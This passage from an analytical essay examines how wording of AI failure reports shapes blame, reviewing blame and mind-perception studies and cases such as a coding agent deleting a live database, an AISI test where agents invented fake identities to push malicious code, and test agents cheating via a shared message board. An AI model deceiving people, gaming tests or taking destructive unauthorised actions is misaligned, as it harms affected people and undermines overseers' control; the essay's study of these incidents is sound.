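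Readers who accept the deflationary account must look for an agent among people or stop looking. They are more likely to look to people if they think of the deletion as something like the dog bite. How much they then blame the companies depends on what they take "it only predicts text" to imply about foresight. If the output was unpredictable, the companies could not have foreseen this particular deletion, which excuses them. But if everyone knows that text predictors make mistakes, the companies should have expected some damaging command sooner or later, which makes their lack of safeguards worse.

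The organisational account leaves little doubt about intention and gives the reader specific precautions to consider. Railway could have applied the delay it already used for deletions made through its website. Cursor could have blocked destructive commands, and Crane's company could have kept the token out of an ordinary file. As with the seat belt, each precaution makes it easier to imagine how the loss could have been prevented. Experiments that vary the wording of a failure report can test some of these predictions.

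### Reasons, causes and purposes

Malle and colleagues argue that people explain unintentional events only by their causes, but explain intentional actions by the agent's reasons, the background to those reasons, or the factors that allowed the action to succeed. For example, a person might say that the coding agent deleted the volume because it wanted to fix a mismatch, because training had made it eager to finish tasks, or because the token had full permissions. The last explanation is organisational, but a person who gives it can still think the agent acted on purpose.

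Some research suggests that people like explanations that refer to a purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of a car in traffic and asked them to write about what it did. One prompt, meant to elicit explanations by purpose, asked why the car took its actions to reach its goal. Another, meant to elicit explanations by mechanism, asked how the scene had influenced the car. A third, meant to elicit counterfactual explanations, asked what changes to the scene would have made the car act differently. A separate group of 382 people then rated the 986 resulting explanations.

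Raters found explanations by purpose slightly more satisfying, complete and detailed than counterfactuals, and explanations by mechanism had an advantage of about the same size. A clearer result was that, whatever the original prompt, raters judged an explanation to be better the more they thought it described the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted quality better than any other feature in the study, including how much the explanation described other road users. It was also the best predictor of whether raters felt that the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

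Even when the researchers asked the writers only to describe the car's actions, 38% of the answers included a purpose, such as waiting to let pedestrians cross. Whether the writers believed they were explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one made no difference to the ratings.

These findings give agentive accounts a limited advantage. People wrote all the explanations, the cars mostly drove sensibly, and nobody rated blame. Prompts about mechanism did as well as those about purpose, so the study does not show that people would prefer "I was trying to fix the mismatch" to a clear description of how a command reached the database. The raters' lower opinion of counterfactuals is a problem for investigators, who often need statements such as "if the token had covered only web domains, the command would have failed".

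People may not rate counterfactual explanations lower for every system. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred counterfactuals when a simple program judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. They suspect that people treat a more complex system as an agent with goals, and then expect the explanation to mention those goals.

### Agency and experience

Judging that a system has goals is part of mind perception, the judgment that something has a mind. The standard account comes from a 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, summarised in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a social robot and God, and judged how capable each was of things such as feeling fear. Their answers fell along two dimensions. *Agency* covers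 making plans and carrying them out, while *experience* covers having sensations and emotions. The robot scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but about as low as a dead person on experience. Other researchers have proposed one, three or five dimensions, but later work on robots has reproduced the original two.

In the theory, people who see agency in something are more likely to hold it responsible for doing wrong, and people who see experience in it are more likely to think that others can wrong it. "I chose to ignore the rule" mainly suggests agency, so under this theory it should attract blame, while "I'm terrified that you will shut me down" mainly suggests experience and should attract sympathy.

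Ladak and colleagues tested how well this holds for real AI systems. They had 975 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, each rate 13 entities from a set of 14 AIs and 12 other things, such as a rock, an ant and a corporation. Each entity came with an image and a two-sentence description written by the researchers. None of the descriptions included a failure or an explanation from an AI. Participants rated each entity's agency, experience and *moral agency* on scales from 0 to 100. Moral agency combined how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

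Scores differed from one AI to another. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, had the highest agency score of the AIs, at 39, but scored lower on moral agency than all but two of the others. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car had the highest moral agency score of the AIs, at 55, level with a chimpanzee but well below a corporation. A robotic vacuum cleaner scored 23. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat on moral agency and about the same as a rock on the capacity for pleasure and pain.

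Across the AIs, people who saw more agency or more experience in a system also attributed more moral agency to it, as the theory predicts for agency at least. But the two dimensions together explained only 11% of the variation. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the harm a system could do also matters. A Diplomacy program cannot kill someone as a car can, however well it plans. The same may apply to language models, since an agent with access to a live database can do damage that the same model in a chat window cannot.

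### Changing the label or the personality

Ratings like these show which judgments go together, but experiments can test whether changing how an AI appears also changes blame. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2024) wrote 24 short accident reports, including one in which a metal rod pierced the shoulder of a worker at a car plant. The reports mentioned an "autonomous robot" half the time and a "machine" the other half, with everything else the same. They blamed nobody and did not explain why the accidents happened.

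In the first study, 145 participants rated the robots 0.27 points higher on agency and 0.29 points higher on blame than the machines, on seven-point scales. A second study with 143 participants found similar differences. Ratings of experience in that study were close to zero under both labels, so people did not need to think a robot had feelings to blame it. In the third study, 282 participants read about a military robot with more or less advanced capabilities, and then about a raid in which a girl died after the robot fired. They gave the more advanced robot an average blame rating of 3.5 and the less advanced one 3.0.

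Blame for the humans hardly changed, even though people seem to have added some blame for the robot. In the first study, participants blamed the safety manager equally whether the report mentioned a robot or a machine. In the third, the commanding officer was rated 5.0 for blame in both versions and the robot's operator 4.7 or 4.9, all well above the robot's rating.

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found a different result for companies in two of three studies. Joo wrote all the scenarios, basing them on real incidents, and none included an explanation from the AI. In the first study, 180 participants each read three of five stories. Across the five stories, an AI showed violent videos to children, labelled photos of Black people as gorillas, discriminated against people with disabilities, gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines, or censored important news. Participants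 rated the AI's awareness, planning, intentional decisions, emotions and personality. They also divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government.

For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, participants gave the AI 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less. The shares of the programmer and the government did not change significantly. Perceived experience predicted the AI's share more strongly than perceived agency did. This is contrary to what Dawtry and Callan found for robots, but their participants perceived almost no experience in those robots. This first study was correlational, so seeing a mind in the AI may not have caused people to blame it.

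In the second study, Joo tried to directly change how much of a mind people saw in the AI, using the vaccine and censorship stories. Some of the 163 participants read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who enjoyed reading and hiking, liked coffee, owned a dog and loved *Star Wars*. The others read the same story without the personal details. The details raised the average rating of the AI's mind from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7, which is still low. This time participants rated each party's fault on its own scale. Those who read about Tay rated the AI's fault 0.66 points higher. Fault ratings for the programmer, the company and the government did not change significantly and, if anything, leaned upwards.

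In the third study, 101 participants again divided 100% of the responsibility. They read about a three-year-old who repeatedly watched a violent cartoon that an AI had let through. Joo now described the company that planned and funded the AI, the programmer who developed it, and a management team that made final decisions together with the algorithm. One version described the AI as Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who played the guitar, had situational awareness and could make intentional decisions. Participants who read about Tony assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the company. The programmer's and management team's shares did not differ significantly between the versions.

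The answer format can explain much of this pattern. Suppose a participant divides the blame by giving the AI 10%, the company 50% and everyone else 40%. If Tony's personality leads the participant to raise the AI's share to 20%, the other shares must fall by a total of 10 points. When each party is rated on a separate scale, the participant can rate the AI as more at fault without changing the other ratings. A fall in the company's share therefore does not prove that anyone thinks better of the company. Joo notes that earlier work by Dong and Bocian found a similar difference between the two formats.

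Arithmetic can explain why someone's share had to fall, but not why the company's did. Joo suggests that a company is a more distant and opaque target than a programmer, whose part in building the AI is obvious. This is plausible but untested. The second and third studies also used different stories and descriptions of the parties, so a better test would give people the same story and have them answer in both ways. Until someone runs that test, Joo's results are better evidence that people divide responsibility differently than that they blame companies less. The difference matters in practice because a court may have to divide fault into shares, while a newspaper reader can blame one party more without blaming another less.

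The third study is also weaker than its summary suggests. Joo used one-tailed tests, which can detect a change in only one direction. The results for both the AI and the company only just passed the usual threshold, and neither would have passed it in a two-tailed test. Tony's description mixed trivia about guitars with a statement that he could make intentional decisions, which is one of the inputs to the Path Model. All the data date from January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when few participants would have talked to an AI that could explain itself.

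### Who chose the harmful method

Carro and Lagnado varied what the AI and the humans did and left out personality. In one version of their bank-hacking stories, the AI chose both the goal and the method, after concluding that money would give it more influence over society. Participants rated its blame at 73 out of 100, almost the same as when the user had asked for money and the AI chose only the method. Describing an AI's ambition may add little blame once it has chosen a harmful method by itself.

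Swapping the roles made a larger difference. When an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the bank, participants rated the human's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25. When an AI made the same decision at a human's request, the AI's blame was rated at 74. People therefore blame an AI less than a human who does the same thing, even when the story describes both as choosing freely.

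Carro and Lagnado then added a company that had developed the AI and either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. This barely changed the ratings for the AI but lowered those for the user, especially when the user had not ordered the hacking. In a final experiment, they split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and the user's at 28, compared with 50 for the user in the earlier version with a single AI.

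These falls occurred on separate scales, so blame for a human can drop even when people don't have to divide 100% among the candidates. A technical explanation that breaks an AI into parts might reduce blame for the user simply by adding more candidates. The comparison is imperfect because Carro and Lagnado recruited participants for the two versions at different times. Still, it is a reason to check how a deflationary account affects blame for people as well as for the AI.

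The researchers did not measure perceived mind, and their wording strongly suggested that the AI was an agent. In the stories where the AI chose the method, it "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the accounts. Participants who blamed it may have been responding to the facts, to this language or to both. In the first study, 26% of participants' explanations for their ratings mentioned intent or foresight and 20% mentioned autonomy, which is consistent with the Path Model.

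### Whether blame comes first

People may decide to blame an AI before they form a picture of it, the reverse of the order assumed so far. A person who is furious about a lost database may want a culprit, and then decide that the AI must have known what it was doing. Malle and colleagues call theories of this kind "blame-early" and their own theory "blame-late". Alicke (2000) argues that bias is central to ordinary blame, not an occasional fault in it. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the Path Model that Spellman co-wrote, proposes a compromise in which judgments run in both directions and people revise them repeatedly.

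Social pressure normally limits how far people can blame first and look for evidence later. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities expect people to justify blame because it can harm everyone involved. Joo points out that an AI, however, does not suffer the consequences that a wrongly accused person would, which makes it a convenient target. People may therefore accept weaker evidence against an AI than against a colleague.

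The correlations in Ladak and colleagues' survey and in Joo's first study could mean that perceiving a mind leads to blame or that blame leads to perceiving a mind. The experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned a label or an invented hobby before participants judged blame. They show that a description can raise both perceived mind and blame, but this does not prove that perceived mind caused the blame. Dawtry and Callan did not test the reverse order in their first two studies. Their argument relies on the reasonable assumption that nobody would have a reason to blame a robot more than a machine without first seeing more agency in it.

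Their third study is better evidence because participants rated the military robot's agency before they read about the girl's death. Blame for the death could not have influenced those ratings, and people who had given the robot more agency still tended to blame it more. But the advanced robot also had better sensors. Participants may have blamed it more because they thought it should have been able to recognise a civilian, and they could judge its capacity that way without thinking it had much of a mind.

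A finding by Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, complicates both directions. Participants blamed an AI less, and thought it had known less, when its decision caused harm than when it got lucky and caused none. If people simply credited a culprit with more of a mind, they should have thought the AI knew more when it caused harm. Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that people want to avoid a gap in which nobody is responsible. On that view, participants may have played down what the AI knew so that a human would have to answer for the harm. If so, their view about who ought to be blamed influenced their picture of the AI after all. The researchers present this as a hypothesis that needs more work.

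A second difficulty is that a general tendency to see AI as humanlike often predicts blame poorly. Perceived mind explained little of the variation in moral agency in the survey by Ladak and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak link between anthropomorphism and the fault that mock jurors gave the AI. The Path Model may explain why. Seeing a mind in something makes it a possible target of blame, but blame for a particular event also depends on whether it caused the event, meant to, and could have prevented it. Someone might think of ChatGPT as a friend and not blame it for a deletion it could not have foreseen, while someone who thinks it has no inner life might still blame it for ignoring an explicit rule.

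A chatbot's explanation can change what people think the AI knew, intended or could have done without making it seem more or less human. For example, "I had no way of knowing that the volume held live data" and "I knew the rule and did not check" imply similar minds, but very different capacities to prevent the harm. Measuring only how humanlike the AI seemed would miss that difference, so experiments also need to measure these more specific judgments.

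## Explanations that describe the AI as an agent

Making a person the subject of an active verb can suggest that they caused an accident. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, participants read about Mrs Smith, who started a fire while reaching for a napkin. In one version "she toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". Participants who read the first version blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Petersen and Almor (2025) describe this experiment in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* and note that other researchers later replicated it. Writers who explain an AI failure similarly choose whether to make the AI, a company or the lost data the subject of the sentence.

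### Four ways to make an AI sound like an agent

The table rewrites one report of the PocketOS deletion. None of the sentences is a quotation.

| Wording | The report | What the wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| Company as subject | "PocketOS lost its live database after its coding tool ran a deletion command." | Nothing about a mind |
| AI as subject | "The agent deleted PocketOS's live database." | The AI did it |
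| Mental verbs | "The agent assumed that the volume held test data and decided to delete it." | A belief and a choice |
| First person | "I assumed that the volume held test data and decided to delete it." | A speaker who can own up |
| Emotion word | "I panicked and deleted the volume." | A feeling, and perhaps a loss of control |

A log could confirm the reports in the top two rows, but not what the others add about the model's internal state.

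Making the AI the subject of a sentence does not necessarily imply that it has a mind. Petersen and Almor cite a study in which this kind of wording led readers to assign more responsibility to radon gas, though presumably few of them thought radon has intentions. They note that researchers do not know whether such sentences make readers see the thing as humanlike or only as the main cause.

Researchers know less about the effects of the first person and emotion words. Petersen and Almor suggest that stopping a chatbot from using "I" might make people see less agency in it, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from three studies by Lee and colleagues, in which a robot described a moral dilemma from its own point of view, with or without an emotional response. *Mindful Explanations* (Hindennach, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the two online studies, but not in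 the laboratory study, people's ratings of how much the robot should be punished varied with how much they thought it could feel.

### Mental verbs and the farm experiment

Hindennach and colleagues looked for mental language in 3,533 articles on explainable AI, a field that develops methods for showing why a system produced its output. They collected 12,893 sentences whose grammatical subject was a term for an AI system, such as "model" or "algorithm". They used software to sort these into 835 groups of similar uses, then examined 46 of the groups by hand.

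Hindennach and colleagues found three types of *mind attribution*, their term for wording that gives an AI mental states it does not necessarily have. Metaphorical attributions (199 sentences) use verbs such as "learn" and "predict", which have an established technical meaning in AI. Attributions of awareness (73 sentences) use verbs such as "consider", which have no such meaning. Attributions of agency (85 sentences) describe a model as making decisions. Researchers do write this way, but the counts don't measure how often, because many of the 46 groups were chosen for scoring especially high or low on measures of mental language. The articles also date from April 2020 or earlier.

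The researchers then tested such wording on readers. They wrote or adapted five versions of a story from Stuart and Kneer's earlier work and gave each of 199 participants one. In the story, a farming company's AI uses a new fertiliser on potato fields. The fertiliser pollutes the groundwater in a dry season, and many people become ill.

One version did not explain how the AI worked. Another attributed a mind to the model by adding that it "can make decisions" and, after mentioning the pollution, that it "considers this". A technical version described calculations to find the fertiliser with the highest yield and added that the information about pollution influenced the model's output. The other two versions replaced the model with a robot called Jarvis, which knew about the pollution in one version but not in the other.

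Participants rated from 1 to 7 how aware the AI was of the possible outcome and how responsible it was for that outcome. They then read that the experts who created the AI knew about the fertiliser's side effects. After rating the experts' responsibility, they rated the AI again.

The mind-attributing version, which said the AI "considers" pollution, raised ratings of the AI's awareness of the harm by 0.84 standard deviations compared with no explanation. Under the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference is between 0.41 and 1.28 (the 95% credible interval). But readers' first ratings of the AI's responsibility were similar in all three versions.

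In the study's central result, participants who had read no explanation lowered their rating of the AI's responsibility by an estimated 0.43 standard deviations after considering the experts, and those who had read the technical version lowered it by 0.36. Those who had read the mind-attributing version hardly changed it, and they tended to hold the experts a little less responsible than the other groups did. Hindennach and colleagues conclude that mind-attributing explanations can conceal human responsibility. A possible reason is that people who see the AI as a calculating tool shift responsibility to its makers when they learn what the makers knew, while people who see it as aware think both the AI and its makers could have prevented the harm.

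The evidence for this effect is weak. The estimated difference between the mind-attributing version and no explanation was 0.46 standard deviations, but its interval, from −0.17 to 1.08, included zero. The intervals for every other effect of these explanations on responsibility also included zero. With about 40 people per version, the study could easily have missed a real effect or produced this pattern by chance. Even participants who read the mind-attributing version rated the experts as clearly more responsible than the AI.

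The result was clearer in the Jarvis stories, where participants held the robot less responsible when it did not know about the pollution, by 0.81 standard deviations (interval 0.27 to 1.34). An explicit statement about what an AI knew may therefore matter more than a mental verb such as "considers". The verb is also ambiguous. Some readers may have taken "considers this" to mean that the model knew about the pollution and used the fertiliser anyway, in which case they were responding to an extra fact in the story and not just to its style.

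### "Dr. A.I." as agent or instrument

Petersen and Almor tested whether agentive wording has less effect on people who know more about AI. They reasoned that people who cannot picture how a system works are more likely to adopt the picture the wording suggests. Earlier studies of robots gave tentative support for this. Factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when a description called it "Paul" and said it waited patiently, but a later study with technology students did not find the same effect.

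Petersen and Almor wrote a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model made by a company called Health A.I. The model recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people go to hospital, one dies, and the families prepare to sue the company. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on what it knew, and "made an error". In the instrument version, the company created Dr. A.I., which "was designed to provide" advice based on the company's data, and a dangerous recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I.

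The researchers recruited 157 psychology and linguistics students at the University of South Carolina and analysed the answers of 122, after excluding those who did not finish or could not recall the story. Participants rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, as well as their own experience with AI, on scales up to 100. The median experience rating was only 10.

The average ratings of responsibility hardly differed between the two versions.

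| Party | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Many participants gave ratings of exactly 0, 50 or 100, so Petersen and Almor argue that averages summarize the data poorly and instead use a statistical model suited to ranked answers. They found an interaction between wording and experience: less experienced participants held the AI more responsible in the agent version than in the instrument version, while more experienced participants did not. They also report that participants at every level of experience held the company less responsible in the agent version, and that this effect was stronger among the more experienced. They warn that describing AI as an agent can lead even experienced people to excuse AI companies.

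That warning has less support than it appears to. Average responsibility for the company was slightly higher in the agent version, the opposite of what the warning implies. A model can find a pattern that averages hide, but the reported statistics also don't match the pattern described, an effect that is present in everyone and becomes stronger with experience. In the model for the company, the effect of wording is negative (z = −2.01) and its interaction with experience is positive (z = 2.42), which means the effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows.

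The model for the AI's responsibility has the same combination of signs (−1.86 and 2.13). Petersen and Almor take this to mean that agentive wording raised the AI's responsibility among inexperienced students. If both models code the two versions the same way, inexperienced students also held the company *more* responsible in the agent version, and only the more experienced held it less responsible. This would fit the averages better, since most of the students had little experience. Petersen and Almor have published their data, so other researchers could settle the question by rerunning the models.

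The study offers better evidence that experience itself matters. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI an average responsibility rating of 60, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34. Other differences between the students may explain this correlation. The story also limits what the study can show about companies, because both versions end with a lawsuit against Health A.I. and every reader learns that the families hold the company responsible.

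### The dispute over "going rogue"

Journalists often have to describe an AI failure in a single headline, as they did in August 2026 after an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, 10 of which led to a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent created fake online identities and used them to press a volunteer project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

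TechSpot's headline, *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, added that the AI had "tried to deceive real developers". Stokel-Walker's report for *Scientific American*, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, was more balanced, but the headline on the page said that AI agents had gone "'rogue' again". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) instead made AISI the subject, writing on his blog that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off.

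AISI had itself removed some of the important restrictions on the agents, whereas "rogue" suggests that the agents broke out of them. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. None of the agents broke out of the sandbox, the isolated environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve by the intended route. The agents had no instructions against targeting people, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. TechSpot's headline identifies the company that built the model but not who gave the agents internet access. Willison's sentence does identify who ran the test, but it leaves out that an agent had invented people to get its code approved.

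Critics soon objected to the phrase "going rogue". Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, a column for *Fortune*, argued that such language is convenient for AI companies because humans seem less responsible if the public believes that agents act autonomously. He quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of "the Anthropic case" that the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, similarly argued that "going rogue" implies an intent that machines lack and moves liability from the programmer to the AI. He attributed AI's mistakes to coding errors or to a lack of rules for writing code.

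Seth's description does not fit the AISI incident, because nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Lewis's explanation is incomplete. The open connection and the faulty prompts were human mistakes of the kind he has in mind, but nobody had programmed the agents to invent identities, and in some runs they took unsanctioned actions even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

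The experts Stokel-Walker interviewed disagreed about what to learn from the case. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks the phrase "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind the incident, and she worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents harmful tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more concerned that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken useful routes their operators had not authorised. Developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this, so he thinks their failure shows how hard it is. Both can be right, because Mitchell is explaining why this incident was possible, while Hobbhahn is asking what agents may do elsewhere.

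Ahmed's claim that the word "rogue" helps companies depends on how readers respond to it, but he gives no evidence of their responses. In *It's Starting to Look Like Frontier AI Labs Will Be Taken Down*, Tangermann (2026) wrote about "rogue" hacking but also warned, in the same headline, of a "storm of product liability suits" against the companies. The farm story and "Dr. A.I." experiments did not clearly show that agentive wording reduces the responsibility people assign to an AI's makers.

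By the autumn, advice against the word "rogue" had become common. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* told journalists how to avoid making machines sound more human than they are. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism but still treated the incidents as serious. So did Archer and Suhendra's *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), subtitled "But they still pose risks." Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing what people build and use a system to do, and attributing agency to those people rather than to the system. They admit that the results can be longer and a little clunky. This advice works well for the decision to allow internet access, but less well for the fake identities, because no person decided to create them.

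### The Swedish television season

A Swedish news story raised the more basic question of whether an AI had been involved at all. On 14 October 2026, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on TV4 in November. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an AI.

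Other outlets varied in how cautiously they reported the claim. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, a summary for the Swedish news service Omni, correctly attributed the claim to *Aftonbladet*'s sources in the text, but the headline stated as fact that an AI agent had deleted the whole season. Another version of the headline for TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* added "rogue" but kept "reportedly". Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) phrased the claim as a question.

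TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, quotes her as blaming the "human factor" and a failed backup. Landymore described this as an attempt to "shift some of the blame away from AI" and noted that Lindqvist's words did not rule out AI involvement. That was a fair reading of her first statement. Two days later, Prada (2026) reported the same explanation under another question headline, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*. On 19 October, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that a TV4 investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

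TV4 is not neutral, and the reports include no server log that outsiders could use to check its finding. But the only evidence that an AI agent was involved comes from unnamed sources, so TV4's account is currently better supported. Some headlines therefore blamed an AI for a deletion it was probably not involved in.

The failed backup matters whichever account is true. Even if an agent had deleted the episodes, somebody would have given it access to the server, and a working backup would have saved the edit. The raw footage survived, so the production team could re-edit the season, but TV4 had to move the premiere to 2027. A headline such as "Failed backup delays Swedish reality show" would have been accurate from the start, but it would have attracted few readers outside Sweden.

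### When agentive language is useful

Some writers defend agentive language because it helps people predict what an AI will do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses it this way in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he discusses whether AI systems could want to harm people. He uses "want" to mean "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", rather than a felt urge. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, compares this to saying that a cat scratching at a door wants to come in. People can say this without knowing what the cat feels, and can check the claim by opening the door.

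Cheung distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human terms to predict behaviour, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats the AI as human in every respect. The strong kind can lead people to underestimate risks as well as exaggerate them. For example, someone might assume that an agent would not go to extreme lengths to pass a pointless test, because a person wouldn't.

Cheung's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible by mistake. Training had made the agents very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One agent found that it could leave messages for others in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents ended up on the resulting message board. Describing these agents as wanting to pass the test would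 have given people a reason to expect cheating, though perhaps not a message board. But explaining behaviour afterwards is easier than predicting it, so the defence would be stronger if people had recorded such predictions in advance.

Agentive language may also make warnings more effective. Petersen and Almor cite research in which it made educational material about viruses more persuasive. An engineer who reads that an agent "will look for another way in" may take more care than one who reads that a configuration "permits unintended requests". However, the research on viruses does not show whether the same is true of warnings about AI.

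AISI's report shows how describing an AI as an agent can lead to practical safeguards. It attributes the incident partly to an agent that "pursued its goal persistently" and kept searching when the task was difficult. If that is correct, similar agents will probably try unexpected routes again when given hard tasks and open access. AISI therefore plans to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, and check that each task has a solution. It also concludes that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

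Researchers can study deception without claiming to know what an AI intends. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) count an agent as deceptive if it systematically tries to make another agent believe something false. They placed agents in a simulated office, where each had to arrange work for an employee. Two of the employees had privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, and other agents kept asking why. The researchers could compare each answer with the messages the agent had read. Of the 135 agents that ran on open-weight models and tried to avoid the colleague, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive.

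This result bears on the disagreement between Mitchell and Hobbhahn. Taraz and colleagues note that the largest real incidents of 2026 all involved agents with an adversarial task, such as hacking, which supports Mitchell. But their experiment involved ordinary office work. They also cite a much smaller real incident from August 2026, in which an agent cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class after its user asked about moving up the waiting list. These cases support Hobbhahn's view that the problem extends beyond agents asked to attack something.

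None of these predictions requires anyone to hold the AI morally responsible, just as a cat can want to come in without deserving blame for scratching the door. In the Path Model of Blame, blame also depends on whether the agent meant to cause the harm and, if not, on whether it had the duty and the capacity to prevent it. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that their actions affected real people, and Taraz and colleagues note that the agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation. Whether or not an agent understood that the maintainer was real, it tried to deceive the maintainer in the behavioural sense, but whether it knowingly attacked a real person remains open.

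Agentive wording is therefore most useful when it names a goal that people can observe in an agent's behaviour and use to predict its next action. "The agent kept trying to get its code approved" does this, because it implies that the agent might try again under a new name, as the one at AISI considered doing. "The agent went rogue" names no goal, so it gives people little idea of what to prevent. "I panicked" is worse, because it implies that a calmer agent would have behaved safely, which nobody has shown. An explanation also has to include the people who set the goal and allowed the access. A useful explanation of the AISI incident would be that the institute gave an agent a hacking task, an open internet connection and no filters, and the agent invented people to get malicious code approved.

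## Explanations that describe the AI as a probability engine

A writer who does not want to say that an AI panicked or went rogue can say instead that it predicted likely words. This is true of the PocketOS deletion and attributes no motives or feelings to the AI. But it also mentions no person or company, so readers have to work out who should have expected the command.

### What the description gets right and what it leaves out

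The Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* points out that next-word prediction does not check whether a sentence is true. This is why a chatbot can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, and how ChatGPT could give New York lawyers court cases that did not exist.

How likely a model is to produce a word depends on later training as well as on how common the word is in the training text. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, it may become more likely to try another command than to stop and ask the user. Training of this kind produced the persistent agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test.

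According to the article, there is also little reason to think that a chatbot's outputs are connected to any internal representation. That is hard to reconcile with Lindsey's experiments, in which Claude sometimes correctly named a concept planted in its activations, so the activation pattern did represent something. Models learn this kind of structure in training and use it to predict words, but the phrase "it predicts words" doesn't describe that structure.

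The largest omission in these explanations is everything outside the model. If a model writes a deletion command in an ordinary chat window, nothing is deleted, because the command is never run. At PocketOS, people had set up the tools, permissions and safeguards, and even a complete description of the model's probabilities would not include them.

### Three levels of description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to explain and predict what a complex system does. The *physical stance* considers the physical causes of its behaviour, the *design stance* considers what the system is for, and the *intentional stance* treats it as an agent with beliefs and goals. If a chess program moves its queen out of danger, an engineer could explain the move by tracing currents through the computer's chips. A programmer could say that the software searches for the move with the best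 score, and an opponent could say that the program wanted to save its queen.

All three explanations can be correct. A full account of the currents would not show that the opponent was wrong, and it would not help anyone beat the program. It can also be true both that the PocketOS agent's model predicted tokens and that the agent was trying to fix a login problem. "It only predicts words" describes the mechanism correctly, but the word "only" wrongly implies that no other description is true.

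*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) places word prediction under the physical stance because it concerns the mechanism that produces the text. But "word" and "prediction" are already abstractions from electrical activity in chips, so word prediction is not the lowest level of description. Someone who refuses to say that an agent was trying to do something because it is really just arithmetic should, by the same reasoning, refuse to say that it predicts words, since it is really just electricity.

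This argument allows for higher-level descriptions but doesn't prove any particular one. Each has to help predict what the agent does. An agent that was trying to fix the login would probably have tried another fix if the deletion command had failed. A malicious agent should also do damage when its task gives it no reason to, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that this one did.

### Why "it predicted likely words" cannot explain one failure

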